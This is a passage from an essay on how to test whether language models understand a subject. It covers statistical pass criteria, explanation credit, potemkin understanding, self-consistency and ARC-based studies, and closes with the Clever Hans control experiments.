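Here $\mathrm{ans}(q)$ is the agent's answer to question $q$, and the left side is its average score over the whole scope, with likelier questions counting for more. The agent must also almost never give a ridiculous answer:

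$$P_{q\sim\Delta}\big(S(q,\mathrm{ans}(q))=0\big)\ \le\ RID$$

The passing grade allows many ordinary mistakes, but the limit $RID$ allows almost no absurd ones. A student who misdates a few treaties may still understand the Second World War, but one who occasionally says that Napoleon commanded the Normandy landings does not.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham set the limit by asking how many questions the agent should be able to get through without giving a ridiculous answer. If it should have a 95% chance of getting through 100, then $(1-RID)^{100}\ge 0.95$, which makes the limit about 0.0005, or one answer in 2,000. They reject a limit of zero because no finite number of questions could show that an agent never gives a ridiculous answer, and because we don't usually conclude from a rare odd lapse that another person understands nothing.

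### How many questions are enough

An examiner can't ask every question in a large scope, so they must draw questions independently at random from $\Delta$, much as Shieber's dart-thrower estimates how much of the board is red. The size of the scope doesn't matter, and it can even be infinite.

Suppose that an agent averages 0.9 on 100 questions. Its average over the whole scope may be lower, because the draw may have favoured it. A standard result in probability called the Chernoff bound limits how much lower. If the true average were $y$, the chance that $n$ random questions would produce an average of $x$ or more, where $x$ is higher than $y$, is at most

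$$e^{-n\,d(x,y)},\qquad d(x,y)=x\ln\frac{x}{y}+(1-x)\ln\frac{1-x}{1-y}$$

The quantity $d$ is 0 when $x$ and $y$ are equal and grows as they move apart. For $x=0.9$ and $y=0.811$ it is about 0.030, so with 100 questions the chance is about $e^{-3}$, or 5%. An examiner who accepts a 5% risk of error can therefore conclude that the true average is at least about 0.81, which meets a passing grade of 0.7 or 0.8. If the passing grade were 0.85, the examiner couldn't tell whether the agent meets it and would have to ask more questions.

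The calculation is simpler for ridiculous answers if the agent hasn't given any. An agent that gives them at a rate $r$ has probability $(1-r)^n$ of answering $n$ questions without one. At the limit of $r = 0.0005$, the chance of 1,000 answers with none ridiculous is 61%, so a clean run of that length is weak evidence that the agent's rate is below the limit. The chance for 10,000 answers is 0.7%, so a clean run of that length is convincing. The table shows the bounds for a 5% risk of error.

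| Questions asked | Highest passing grade that an average of 0.9 supports | Highest plausible rate of ridiculous answers after none | The same after three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.811 | 3.0% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.875 | 0.30% | 0.94% |
| 10,000 | 0.892 | 0.030% | 0.094% |
| 100,000 | 0.898 | 0.0030% | 0.0094% |

The limit is 0.05%, so 1,000 answers with no ridiculous ones are too few, about 6,000 are just enough, and 10,000 are more than enough. By the same formula, one ridiculous answer in 10,000 would leave the examiner undecided. An agent that gave three would have to answer nearly 20,000 questions in total, without giving a fourth, to meet the limit.

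Failing an agent takes fewer questions than passing it. If 1% of its answers are ridiculous, 100 questions aren't enough to fail it, but 1,000 are. The procedure therefore has three outcomes: the agent understands, it doesn't, or the examiner needs to ask more questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham prove that the probability of either verdict being wrong is at most the chosen level.

Their rule of thumb is 1,000 questions to estimate the average score and 10,000 to estimate how often the answers are ridiculous. A school exam could not be that long, but a machine can answer that many questions. People usually have to mark the answers, and at $10 each, marking 10,000 costs $100,000. The examiner has to pay again whenever the developer retrains the model or the questions change.

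### What an explanation is worth

Teachers learn more from each question by adding "explain your answer". Leyton-Brown and Shoham count an explanation as good if it gives a procedure that would also answer many other questions. For a sum, the procedure might be the working or a computer program. An agent asked whether John works for Acme might point to Acme's list of employees, which shows the examiner how the agent would answer the same question about anybody else. The agent then gets credit for all the questions the procedure covers.

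In the paper's example, half the questions in a scope are about multiplication and half are about literature. The agent states its procedure for multiplying, and the examiner works out what score that procedure earns. The examiner then asks only about literature, where the agent gets a third of the answers right. Literature makes up half the grade, so uncertainty about it counts half as much in the overall average. Uncertainty about an average normally shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many, and each literature question is worth four ordinary ones. For rare ridiculous answers, uncertainty about how often they occur shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of questions, so each literature question is worth about two.

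Explanations usefully reduce the number of answers needed where the test is longest, but not dramatically. If the multiplication procedure never gives a ridiculous answer, the examiner needs about 3,000 clean answers on literature instead of 6,000 on everything. Explanations would have to cover about five sixths of the scope to reduce the number to 1,000.

An explanation can also count against the agent. A pupil who says "I saw 'altogether', so I added" has told the teacher how they will answer every problem of that kind, something thousands of textbook problems might never have revealed.

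All of this assumes that the agent used the procedure it states and would apply that procedure reliably to every question it covers. Leyton-Brown and Shoham admit that the second assumption is optimistic. A pupil can recite the rule that rows of chairs call for multiplication and then add instead. A language model generates its explanation as text, just as it generates its answer, so the explanation may not describe how the model reached the answer. Experimenters have since found models breaking rules that they had stated correctly.

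Leyton-Brown and Shoham give an example from November 2023 of a bogus explanation. They told ChatGPT that B happened during A, and that C started after A did and ended before B did, and asked whether B or C started first. The information doesn't settle this. ChatGPT reasoned in numbered steps that A started first, then gave the order as B, C, A. When they reminded it that events have duration, it apologised and gave the order as A, C, B. Leyton-Brown and Shoham accept only unambiguous procedures as explanations, such as program code that the examiner could run. Running the code shows what it does, but the examiner still has to trust that the model would use it next time.

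### Understanding as its observable effects

Leyton-Brown and Shoham offer their test as a definition of understanding, not only as evidence for it. They defend this with pragmatism, the philosophical tradition of the American Charles Sanders Peirce. Peirce held in 1878 that our idea of a thing consists entirely of our idea of its conceivable practical effects, so two concepts with the same practical consequences are one concept. On this view, once we know how well an agent answers, we learn nothing more about whether it understands by inspecting its internal workings.

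Christopher Potts and colleagues had argued against behavioural tests in 2021, calling them fallible and open to manipulation. They preferred either to examine a system's internal workings or to check how the objects inside it correspond to things in the world. Leyton-Brown and Shoham agree that the existing tests were the wrong ones. They think the alternatives capture real intuitions but are too vague for anyone to apply.

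Block's lookup machine is also a counterexample to this definition, because a table with a good answer to every question in the scope would meet both conditions. A committed pragmatist can accept that such a table understands, but anyone who agrees with Block that it doesn't has to treat the test as evidence of understanding rather than a definition of it.

Peirce's maxim also covers more than Leyton-Brown and Shoham use it for, because the practical effects of understanding include everything people do with it, and their test counts only answers. They acknowledge that a dog shows it understands a command by obeying, and that we might show we understand someone's sorrow by embracing them. A pupil might answer every written question about rows of chairs correctly but bring fifteen chairs for seven rows of eight when setting out a hall. Even a pragmatist should say that this pupil lacks some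 understanding.

### Who sets and marks the exam

Leyton-Brown and Shoham take the scope as given, but the result of the test can depend on who chooses it. Suppose a textbook uses "altogether" for multiplication in only one problem in 5,000, and the pupil with the "altogether" rule gets everything else right. The pupil's rate of ridiculous answers is 0.0002, which is within the limit, so by the definition this pupil understands the textbook's word problems. If a new edition uses the word that way in one problem in ten, the same pupil fails. Because the probabilities are part of the definition, people who disagree about whether the pupil understands multiplication may also disagree about the scope, but the scope is at least a more definite thing to argue about.

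The use of an average is also questionable. For a scope made up entirely of open problems, Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest using the agent's best score instead, since someone who settled whether P = NP would need no further evidence that they understood the theory of computing.

Another difficulty is that most tests ask each question in only one way. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested 21 models on several wordings of each problem in GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems. The median model solved about 94% of the problems. It failed at least one rewording of 18% of the problems it had solved in the original wording, and solved at least one rewording of 64% of those it had missed. The original wording didn't consistently help or hurt the models. A test that uses one wording may therefore get the average score about right, but it won't show which correct answers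 would become wrong if the question were rephrased.

Somebody also has to decide which answers are ridiculous, and a limit of one in 2,000 requires very accurate marking. If an examiner wrongly marked one answer in 1,000 as ridiculous, a perfect agent would get about ten such marks in 10,000 answers and would almost certainly fail. Leyton-Brown and Shoham also suggest that examiners can add new ridiculous answers as they come up, without specifying them all in advance. They think this is fair to a developer who claims that a model understands something. It prevents developers from training a model to avoid a known list, but the guarantee about errors assumes fixed scoring, and an examiner who decides what is ridiculous after reading the answers could fail any agent.

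### The easy questions

Leyton-Brown and Shoham also warn that examiners may leave out questions whose answers are too obvious, because people share a vast amount of common sense and wouldn't think to test it. A model might then do well on the sophisticated questions in a scope and fail the obvious ones. Leyton-Brown and Shoham weren't sure how serious this was, since a model without this common sense would arguably fail on the sophisticated questions sooner or later.

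By 2026 this reassurance looked weak. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of questions that are easy for people but that at least one model had missed. The researchers, all at Google, began with models' mistakes that people had posted on social media after new releases, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them (four). Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

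Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions in 136 families, each with a seed question and three close variants. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four tries. On a single try, the best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Under the four-try rule, they passed 86% of the families on average. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed the most, at 92.4%, compared with 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 18.6% for the weakest model.

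If errors fell at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would give sixteen correct answers in a row in only $0.97^{16}$, or 61%, of the families. The best five models did much better than that, so their errors must bunch in a minority of families. But when they had four tries, all five solved every family at least once, so they aren't simply unable to do those tasks. In psychologists' terms, they seem to have the competence, but their performance is unreliable on particular kinds of task.

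In 2024 Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded that language models understood only very narrow scopes, such as the capital cities of countries, and failed on anything larger or more demanding. At first sight, the exam results seem to confirm that this is still true. The average score of 97% is above any reasonable passing grade, but the 3% error rate is sixty times the limit for ridiculous answers. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions for "shock value", meaning that a wrong answer from a leading model would look absurd.

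However, the exam isn't a random sample of a scope. A seed question qualified only if at least one of five models available in spring 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. Discarding the questions that every model gets right makes the error rate higher than it would be over all easy questions. *HumanVQA* (2026), which compares people and models on questions about pictures, gives an idea of how much. It has 518 questions that at least 85% of participants answered correctly, and all eleven strong models solved 261 of them. Keeping only the other 257 would roughly double every model's error rate on the easy questions.

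Doubling is far less than a sixtyfold increase. An error rate of 3% on the exam would fit within the limit over all easy questions only if the researchers had rejected about 59 of every 60 candidate questions because no model missed them. That is conceivable for written questions but seems unlikely for pictures, because nearly half of the easy questions in *HumanVQA* were missed by at least one strong model. The models there mostly missed different questions, and only two of the 518 were missed by nine or more of the eleven models.

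People make mistakes on such questions too. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed question correctly, but that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models. *HumanVQA* has 18 questions that all eleven strong models got right and at least half of the participants got wrong. If miscounting mugs is a ridiculous answer that shows a lack of understanding, then most people don't understand mugs either. We forgive people because we attribute such mistakes to inattention, and they usually give the right answer when asked to look again. A scoring function that only compares answers with questions can't take this into account. The sensible response is to give a miscount a low mark instead of 0, but then the exam's 3% no longer shows that the models break the limit.

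Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped the models much less with pictures than with text. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, adds that 31% of the wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% from miscounting objects. Leyton-Brown and Shoham tie understanding to a scope, so they can say without contradiction that a model understands algebra but not pictures of mugs. This makes the uneven record of recent models less puzzling, although a defender of the models could abuse the idea by choosing a scope that covers only what they do well.

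### Admitting ignorance

Another of Leyton-Brown and Shoham's complaints in 2024 was that models couldn't say "I don't know". In their framework, a model that doesn't know an answer will usually do better to admit it than to risk a ridiculous one. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from an independent firm that compares models, measures how often they do this on factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. The firm takes the questions that a model failed to answer correctly and calculates the share on which it gave a wrong answer, as opposed to declining or getting the answer partly right:

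$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect}+\text{partial}+\text{not attempted}}$$

If a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, 18 wrong and 2 partly right, and declines the other 10, its rate of guessing among the 30 questions that it couldn't answer is 18 / 30, or 60%.

Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort, both from Google, had the lowest rates, at 4%. Current models can therefore decline to answer, and the complaint made in 2024 no longer applies to all of them.

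Claude Fable 5.2, the most knowledgeable model, answered 79% of the questions correctly, but it wasn't cautious. Its net score, which rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores the rest, was 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, so it guessed on more than half of those it couldn't answer.

A low rate of guessing doesn't show much knowledge either. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, had a rate of only 8%, among the lowest on the list. A model can achieve this by declining to answer nearly every question. Such a model gets a net score of about 0, and every refusal counts the same, whether the question is obscure or elementary. Leyton-Brown and Shoham's scoring function is better in this respect, because the examiner can give "I don't know" a low mark on questions that anyone who understood the subject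 could answer.

A wrong guess also needn't be ridiculous. Dating a minor court ruling to 1987 instead of 1986 lowers a model's average score, but the answer isn't absurd. A model can therefore guess often and rarely give a ridiculous answer, so we can't use its guessing rate to judge whether it meets the stricter of the two conditions. The choice of questions is also a problem. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the "saturated" questions, which the models had largely mastered, and this lowered most scores. The benchmark now separates the leading models better, but it is a less representative sample of legal or medical knowledge.

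## Using a concept as well as defining it

A school exam might have thirty questions, while Leyton-Brown and Shoham's test needs about ten thousand. Teachers are usually right to trust the short exam. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why short exams work for people and argues that the explanation may not hold for language models. We expect a pupil who can define a concept to be able to use it, but a model may define it correctly and then misuse it in ways no person would.

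### Why short exams work for people

People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and each way produces a regular pattern of mistakes. Mancoridis and colleagues give the example of the haiku, a three-line poem with five, seven and five syllables. Someone who believes the middle line has eight syllables will write haikus that are all wrong in the same way. A teacher who knows the usual mistakes can catch each one with just a question or two.

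To state this formally, let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as poems that might be haikus. An interpretation of the concept is a function

$$f:\mathcal{X}\to\{0,1\}$$

which gives 1 to each text that the person counts as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, $f^*$, is correct. The set $\mathcal{F}_h$ contains all the interpretations that people might hold. A keystone set $S$ is a minimal set of texts on which only the correct human interpretation gets everything right:

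$$\text{if } f\in\mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x)=f^*(x) \text{ for every } x\in S,\ \text{ then } f=f^*$$

Suppose, to keep things simple, that people only ever hold three interpretations of "haiku". The table shows the verdict of each on three poems.

| Interpretation | Poem with 5, 7, 5 syllables | Poem with 5, 8, 5 | Poem with 4, 4, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The middle line has eight syllables | 0 | 1 | 0 |
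| Any three short lines will do | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second poem is a keystone set by itself, because only a person with the correct interpretation rejects it. On each of the other two poems, a person with one of the mistaken interpretations would also answer correctly.

A model could count syllables correctly but reject any haiku that mentions a cat. It would reject the second poem, as it should, and so pass the exam without having the concept. The teacher would never think to check for this mistake because no pupil makes it. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. They use "potemkin" for each wrong verdict by a system that passed the keystone questions.

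Exams designed for people are valid for language models if the set of interpretations that models can have, $\mathcal{F}_l$, is the same as the set that people can have, $\mathcal{F}_h$. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because an exam would also work if every misunderstanding peculiar to models happened to make them fail it. Examiners can't count on that, since they chose the questions to catch human mistakes.

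A model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should score about 95% on other questions of the same kind. Potemkins cast doubt on whether that score also predicts how well the model does the other things people do with a concept. In Leyton-Brown and Shoham's terms, the exam covers only part of the scope we care about.

The definition is also very strict, because one wrong verdict makes an interpretation incorrect. Taken literally, it implies that someone who knows what a haiku is but miscounts one syllable has the wrong interpretation. Leyton-Brown and Shoham avoid this by allowing a small rate of errors. Anyone looking for potemkins in practice needs some other way to tell a wrong interpretation from a slip.

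### One definition and three uses

In the main experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues took the definition of a concept as its keystone. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku and the slant rhyme; 9 ideas from game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. They asked seven models to define each concept and then set them three kinds of task:

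- **Classifying:** The model decides whether an example is an instance of the concept. The researchers wrote or collected the literary examples, economics PhD students made up the games, and psychologists judged whether posts from a Reddit forum showed a given bias.
- **Generating:** The model produces an example that satisfies extra conditions. It might have to write an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity".
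- **Editing:** The model changes an example so that it becomes, or stops being, an instance of the concept. It might fill in the missing part of a haiku.

GPT-4o provides a clear case of a potemkin. It correctly explained that in an ABAB poem the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The researchers then gave it a poem whose first line ended in "out" and asked for the missing last word of the third line. It chose "soft". When they asked whether the two words rhyme, it seemed to recognise that they don't.

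The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues calculated a potemkin rate, based on the share of questions a model got wrong about concepts it had defined correctly. The overall rate was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing.

The models got about 28% of the classifications wrong. The first figure is 55% because the researchers doubled the error rate. A guesser gets half of all yes-or-no questions wrong, so doubling makes 1 correspond to guessing. The other two rates are ordinary error rates, because guessing doesn't help much with writing or editing an example. In the conference proceedings, Mancoridis and colleagues give the overall classifying rate as 0.44, but this must be a misprint, because the lowest rate for any of the seven models was 0.47.

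The averages hide large differences between subjects. The table gives each subject's share of wrong answers after a correct definition, as a simple average over the seven models with the doubling removed.

| Subject | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| All questions together | 28% | 40% | 40% |

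The tasks behind the 71%, the most striking figure, were demanding. An outcome of a game is Pareto optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. To generate an example, a model might have had to fill a three-by-three table with payoffs, all different, so that exactly four outcomes were Pareto optimal. A student who understands the idea could easily make a mistake here. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed every game theory task of this kind, while Claude 3.5 got nearly four in five right. Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 edits, so the overall figure for editing mostly reflects performance in game theory.

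The rates describe the seven models, which date from 2024 and early 2025 and were several generations old by late 2026. We need newer experiments to tell whether the problem has lasted.

### Do people who can define a concept always use it correctly?

The experiment assumes that they do, and this is its weakest point. Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the definition, classifying, generating and editing tasks to a comparison group of people. They say the tasks weren't too hard, and support this with selected mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. These mistakes are convincing, but they don't show how many of the other wrong answers people would also have given.

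*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed papers that introduce benchmarks and found that 305 didn't compare models with people, while 146 did. A human comparison matters more here than in most benchmarks, because potemkins are by definition failures that people who passed the keystone wouldn't show.

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this criticism forcefully. Some students memorise definitions they can't apply, like the pupil who knew the multiplication table but not what to do with rows of chairs, so a definition isn't a keystone even for people. The post also objects that Mancoridis and colleagues offer no way to prove that a set of questions is a keystone set, and that doubling the error rate seems designed to make the numbers bigger. Its author still doubts that people would get 20% to 30% of the questions wrong, and considers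 the results at least some evidence that models generalise badly.

The complaint about doubling is only partly fair, since Mancoridis and colleagues state clearly what they did. The post's corrected table also halves the rates for generating and editing, which had not been doubled, so it makes the models look better than they were.

Mancoridis and colleagues don't appear to have replied to the post, but they anticipated the objection about definitions in their paper. They grant that we might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until we see the student use it a few times. They therefore simulated a stricter exam, which a model passed only if it defined the concept and also classified several examples correctly. Models that passed this exam did only slightly better on ten further questions. For people, we would expect a few correct uses to be much more reassuring than a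 definition alone. In the proceedings, they describe a person who inspires confidence as one who can define a haiku and also provide a few examples.

### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that misapplies a concept might have a slightly mistaken but stable idea of it, like a pupil who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables, or it might have no stable idea at all. To distinguish these possibilities, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to produce five examples and five non-examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, they then showed each model its own answers and asked whether each one was an example of the concept.

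This test needs no answer key, because it only checks whether a model's answers are consistent with each other. It therefore misses consistent mistakes. The pupil with the eight-syllable rule, for example, would approve all his own wrong haikus. The average incoherence score was 0.22, where 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means guessing, which would produce contradictions half the time. Models therefore contradicted about one in nine of their own classifications. GPT-4o did so about a third of the time, while o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, did so less than 2% of the time.

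A second, automated procedure builds on the same idea and works for any subject:

1. Ask the model a question from a standard benchmark, and continue only if it answers correctly.
2. Ask it to write five further questions that test the same concept.
3. Have it answer each one, and also produce a version of the answer with a subtle error.
4. Show it each answer in a new conversation and ask whether the answer is correct.

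The procedure counts a potemkin when the model marks its own proper answer wrong or accepts the sabotaged one. The average rate was 0.62, but this figure is again doubled, so the verdicts were unexpected about 31% of the time. In one example, the model correctly worked out that two people are third cousins if the grandfather of one's father and the grandfather of the other's mother were brothers, but then rejected its own answer.

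Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound on the true one. If a model gives a wrong answer and then approves it, the procedure misses the misunderstanding. If it gives a right answer and then rejects it, the same model has still made a mistake, this time in marking. This argument treats every disagreement as a failure of understanding, but a slip in arithmetic also produces a disagreement. The rate is therefore a lower bound on how often models make mistakes, but not necessarily on how often they lack the concept.

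Mancoridis, its first author, has since repeated the test of self-agreement on newer models. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts from standard benchmarks. They reversed the scale, so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. The models scored 0.89 when judging their own examples of a concept and 0.67 when judging their own non-examples. The average is 0.78, equivalent to an incoherence of 0.22, the same as in 2025. The models and concepts were different, so the comparison isn't clean, but it gives no sign that the problem has gone away.

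In one of the harder tests, the model had to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, and then solve the question it had written. GPT-5.2 scored only 0.13. We can't tell from a failure whether the model rewrote the question badly or solved it badly.

A model's agreement with itself doesn't show understanding either. The pupil who adds whenever a problem contains "altogether" is consistent and often wrong, and a model that accepts every answer it reads will accept its own. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared models' consistency with how often they repeated medical claims that doctors had confirmed were errors. The more consistent models repeated more of them, even after allowing for their scores on medical exam questions. The comparison covers only ten models, and much of the effect came from a single test, in which the model gives an answer with incomplete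 reasons and then judges it. It is still a reason not to take self-agreement as a sign of reliability.

### Five uses of one rule

Concepts like "analogy" have unclear boundaries, and experts may disagree about whether a Reddit post shows a bias. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) avoids this problem by using puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one puzzle, each row of a three-by-three grid contains one grey cell, and the cell's position determines the colour of the whole row in the second grid. In the ordinary test, the solver applies the rule to one new grid.

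Beger and colleagues, who work at the Santa Fe Institute, asked for five more uses of the same rule:

- **Definition:** Write a computer program that carries out the rule.
- **Classification:** Look at five new pairs of grids and say which of them follow the rule, without a single mistake.
- **Generation:** Invent a new pair that follows the rule.
- **Editing:** Repair a pair that somebody has corrupted.
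- **Inversion:** Given a second grid, find a first grid that the rule would turn into it.

For each puzzle they had one program that produced new examples and another that checked them, so no person had to judge the answers. They ran five models twice on the 400 training puzzles of the first version of ARC, which several of the models had probably seen in training. They also made 50 new puzzles by hand. The table gives the share of puzzles each model solved. The fourth column gives the shares we would expect if success at one use were unrelated to success at the others.

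| Model | Ordinary test | All five uses | Expected for five unrelated uses | New puzzles: ordinary test | New puzzles: all five uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 47% | 34% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 58% | 40% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 38% | 30% | 64% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63% | 39% | 20% | 17% | 2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 73% | 21% | 8% | 24% | 1% |

The three proprietary models, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Claude, solved 84% to 89% of the old puzzles on the ordinary test. The five models passed all five uses on only 21% to 58% of the old puzzles and 1% to 8% of the new ones. Gemini and Claude were nearly level on the ordinary test, but Gemini passed all five uses on 58% of the old puzzles and Claude on 38%.

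Much of this fall is arithmetic. If a solver has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of five unrelated tasks, it succeeds at all five only $0.9^5$, or 59%, of the time. Beger and colleagues therefore multiplied each model's five success rates together to get an independence baseline. For GPT-5.4 this is

$$0.736\times0.838\times0.772\times0.840\times0.851\approx0.34$$

All five models beat their baselines, by 7 to 19 points. This is unsurprising, because some puzzles are easier than others, and a model that succeeds at one use of an easy rule tends to succeed at the rest. The baseline is therefore the lowest score we would expect, and the highest possible is the model's score on its worst single use, which for GPT-5.4 is 74%, on definitions. GPT-5.4 actually scored 47%, well below what we would expect if finding the right rule guaranteed success at every use.

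Failures may also come from general unreliability rather than from switching between uses. GPT-5.4 passed all five uses on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in the other, but only 146 puzzles were the same. To separate the two causes, Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything and tested it again with equal numbers of questions. Testing five different uses once each exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% when one use was tested five times. So most of the failures would have appeared even if the same use had been tested repeatedly. The remaining difference almost disappears (15.0% against 14.4%) when generation is left out.

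Beger and colleagues also mostly set the models to low reasoning effort, because testing five uses multiplied the cost. When they switched off Claude's extended thinking, its score on all five uses fell from 38% to 22%. More reasoning might have raised the scores considerably, but nobody has shown by how much. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, and the newer versions of ARC, including an interactive one, are harder in other ways.

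Beger and colleagues didn't test people on the five uses either. For each new puzzle, they asked at least one colleague, and usually two or three, to solve it in the ordinary way, with several attempts allowed, and kept it if at least one succeeded. For the old puzzles, a large earlier study had recorded people's answers to the ordinary test, and 374 of the 400 puzzles had drawn at least one wrong answer. Beger and colleagues reused these wrong answers as false examples for classification, and they were the hardest for the models to reject. On the new puzzles, the models accepted between 47% and 71% of the human mistakes. Such mistakes often come from a reasonable misreading of the puzzle, and a small set of examples can fit more than one rule, so a careful person might also accept some of them.

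### Breaking a rule after stating it

The program that a model writes for the definition task states its rule exactly, which allows a sharper test. Beger and colleagues took the cases in which the program solved all of the puzzle's original examples and checked whether the model's answers in three other uses agreed with what the program would have produced. Correct answers agreed 99.1% of the time, but wrong answers agreed only 21.1% of the time, so in nearly four out of five mistakes the model contradicted a rule it had written correctly.

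The second figure is easy to misread because it covers only the wrong answers, which were few. After writing a correct program, the models misjudged about 7% of the classification examples and got about 16% of the generation tasks and 10% of the inversion tasks wrong. Altogether, they contradicted their own programs in about one answer in thirteen. The error rate after a correct program was much higher on the new puzzles, at about 24%.

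Those numbers are still worrying for anyone who wants to give a model credit for the procedure it states, as Leyton-Brown and Shoham proposed. However, every use began in a fresh conversation, so the model couldn't see its program and had to work out the rule again from the examples. A person who had found the rule once would remember it. Some of the contradictions may therefore come from inferring a different rule the second time, rather than from failing to follow a known rule. Showing the model its own program before the other tasks would distinguish these explanations.

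Models are sometimes inconsistent even when they have nothing to infer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) had models check proofs in elementary logic. One standard step goes from "P or not Q" and "Q" to "P". A strict reader could object that the second statement should be "not not Q". Always rejecting such steps or always accepting them would be understandable, but GPT-5.2 sometimes raised this objection and marked the step as an error, and in other proofs accepted steps of exactly the same form.

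### Whether models misunderstand as people do

People who can define a concept can usually use it, because both abilities seem to draw on the same grasp of the concept. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that we shouldn't assume the same of language models. Researchers who trace computations inside models find many mechanisms working in parallel, some reliable and some crude, which reinforce or override one another. The mechanisms that produce a good definition of a rhyme scheme may have little to do with the ones that choose a rhyming word. If so, a correct definition tells us less about a model than about a pupil, and so does a failure, since a crude mechanism may have overridden a sound one.

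The separation isn't universal. Queloz and Beckmann describe research finding that Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, uses the same 28 artificial neurons for ordinary sums and for questions about months. When asked which month comes eight months after June, it adds 8 to 6 and converts 14 into February. When different uses of a concept share machinery like this, success at one is good evidence of success at another. Whether a correct definition is good evidence that a model understands a concept probably varies from concept to concept.

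Models also sometimes make the same mistakes as people. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people and language models the same everyday reasoning problems and compared their answers item by item. Both got many of the same problems wrong, sometimes because a single word had been changed. For 15 of 22 combinations of problem type and wording, one model, gemma-4-12b, matched individual people's answers about as well as people matched each other's. This is the opposite of what the potemkin account would lead us to expect, at least for everyday reasoning.

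It still does not meet the condition that Mancoridis and colleagues set. Models could make every common human mistake and also a few of their own, and a single non-human mistake is enough to let a model pass an exam without understanding the concept. Teachers learned which questions to ask by watching generations of pupils go wrong, and pupils' mistakes have stayed much the same. To write keystone questions for models, an examiner would have to collect the models' own misunderstandings, and do it again whenever a new model had different ones.

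## Control experiments: other explanations for right and wrong answers

Keystone questions work only if the examiner already knows which misunderstandings to look for. Psychologists who study animals and infants seldom know this in advance, so they run control experiments. They think of another way the subject could have produced the same behaviour, then change the conditions so that the two explanations predict different results.

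### Clever Hans

In Germany in 1904, a horse called Clever Hans seemed able to do arithmetic, tell the time, recognise playing cards and identify the composer of a piece of music. He tapped a hoof to give a number or to choose one of several options. Many people suspected his trainer of a hoax, but Hans could also perform when the trainer was absent. An official study concluded that his abilities were genuine, and most experts of the time agreed.

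The psychologist Oscar Pfungst solved the puzzle in 1907, with experiments that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell retells in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. Pfungst varied what the questioner knew and what the horse could see. Hans couldn't answer if the questioner didn't know the answer or if Hans couldn't see the questioner's face, though neither should matter to a horse that can add. Pfungst concluded that Hans had been watching for slight changes of expression, which told him when to stop tapping. People made these expressions unintentionally, and Hans could still read Pfungst's face when Pfungst tried to suppress them.

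Hans had performed without his trainer, which ruled out signals from the trainer, but nobody had thought of signals that questioners gave unintentionally. More questions of the same kind would not have helped, because a horse that could add and a horse that could read faces would both succeed as long as the questioner knew the answer and stood in view. The likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence, was therefore about 1. Even if Hans had passed a test of 10,000 questions like Leyton-Brown and Shoham's, the statistics would have guaranteed only that he would keep succeeding under the same conditions.

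### Mitchell's six principles

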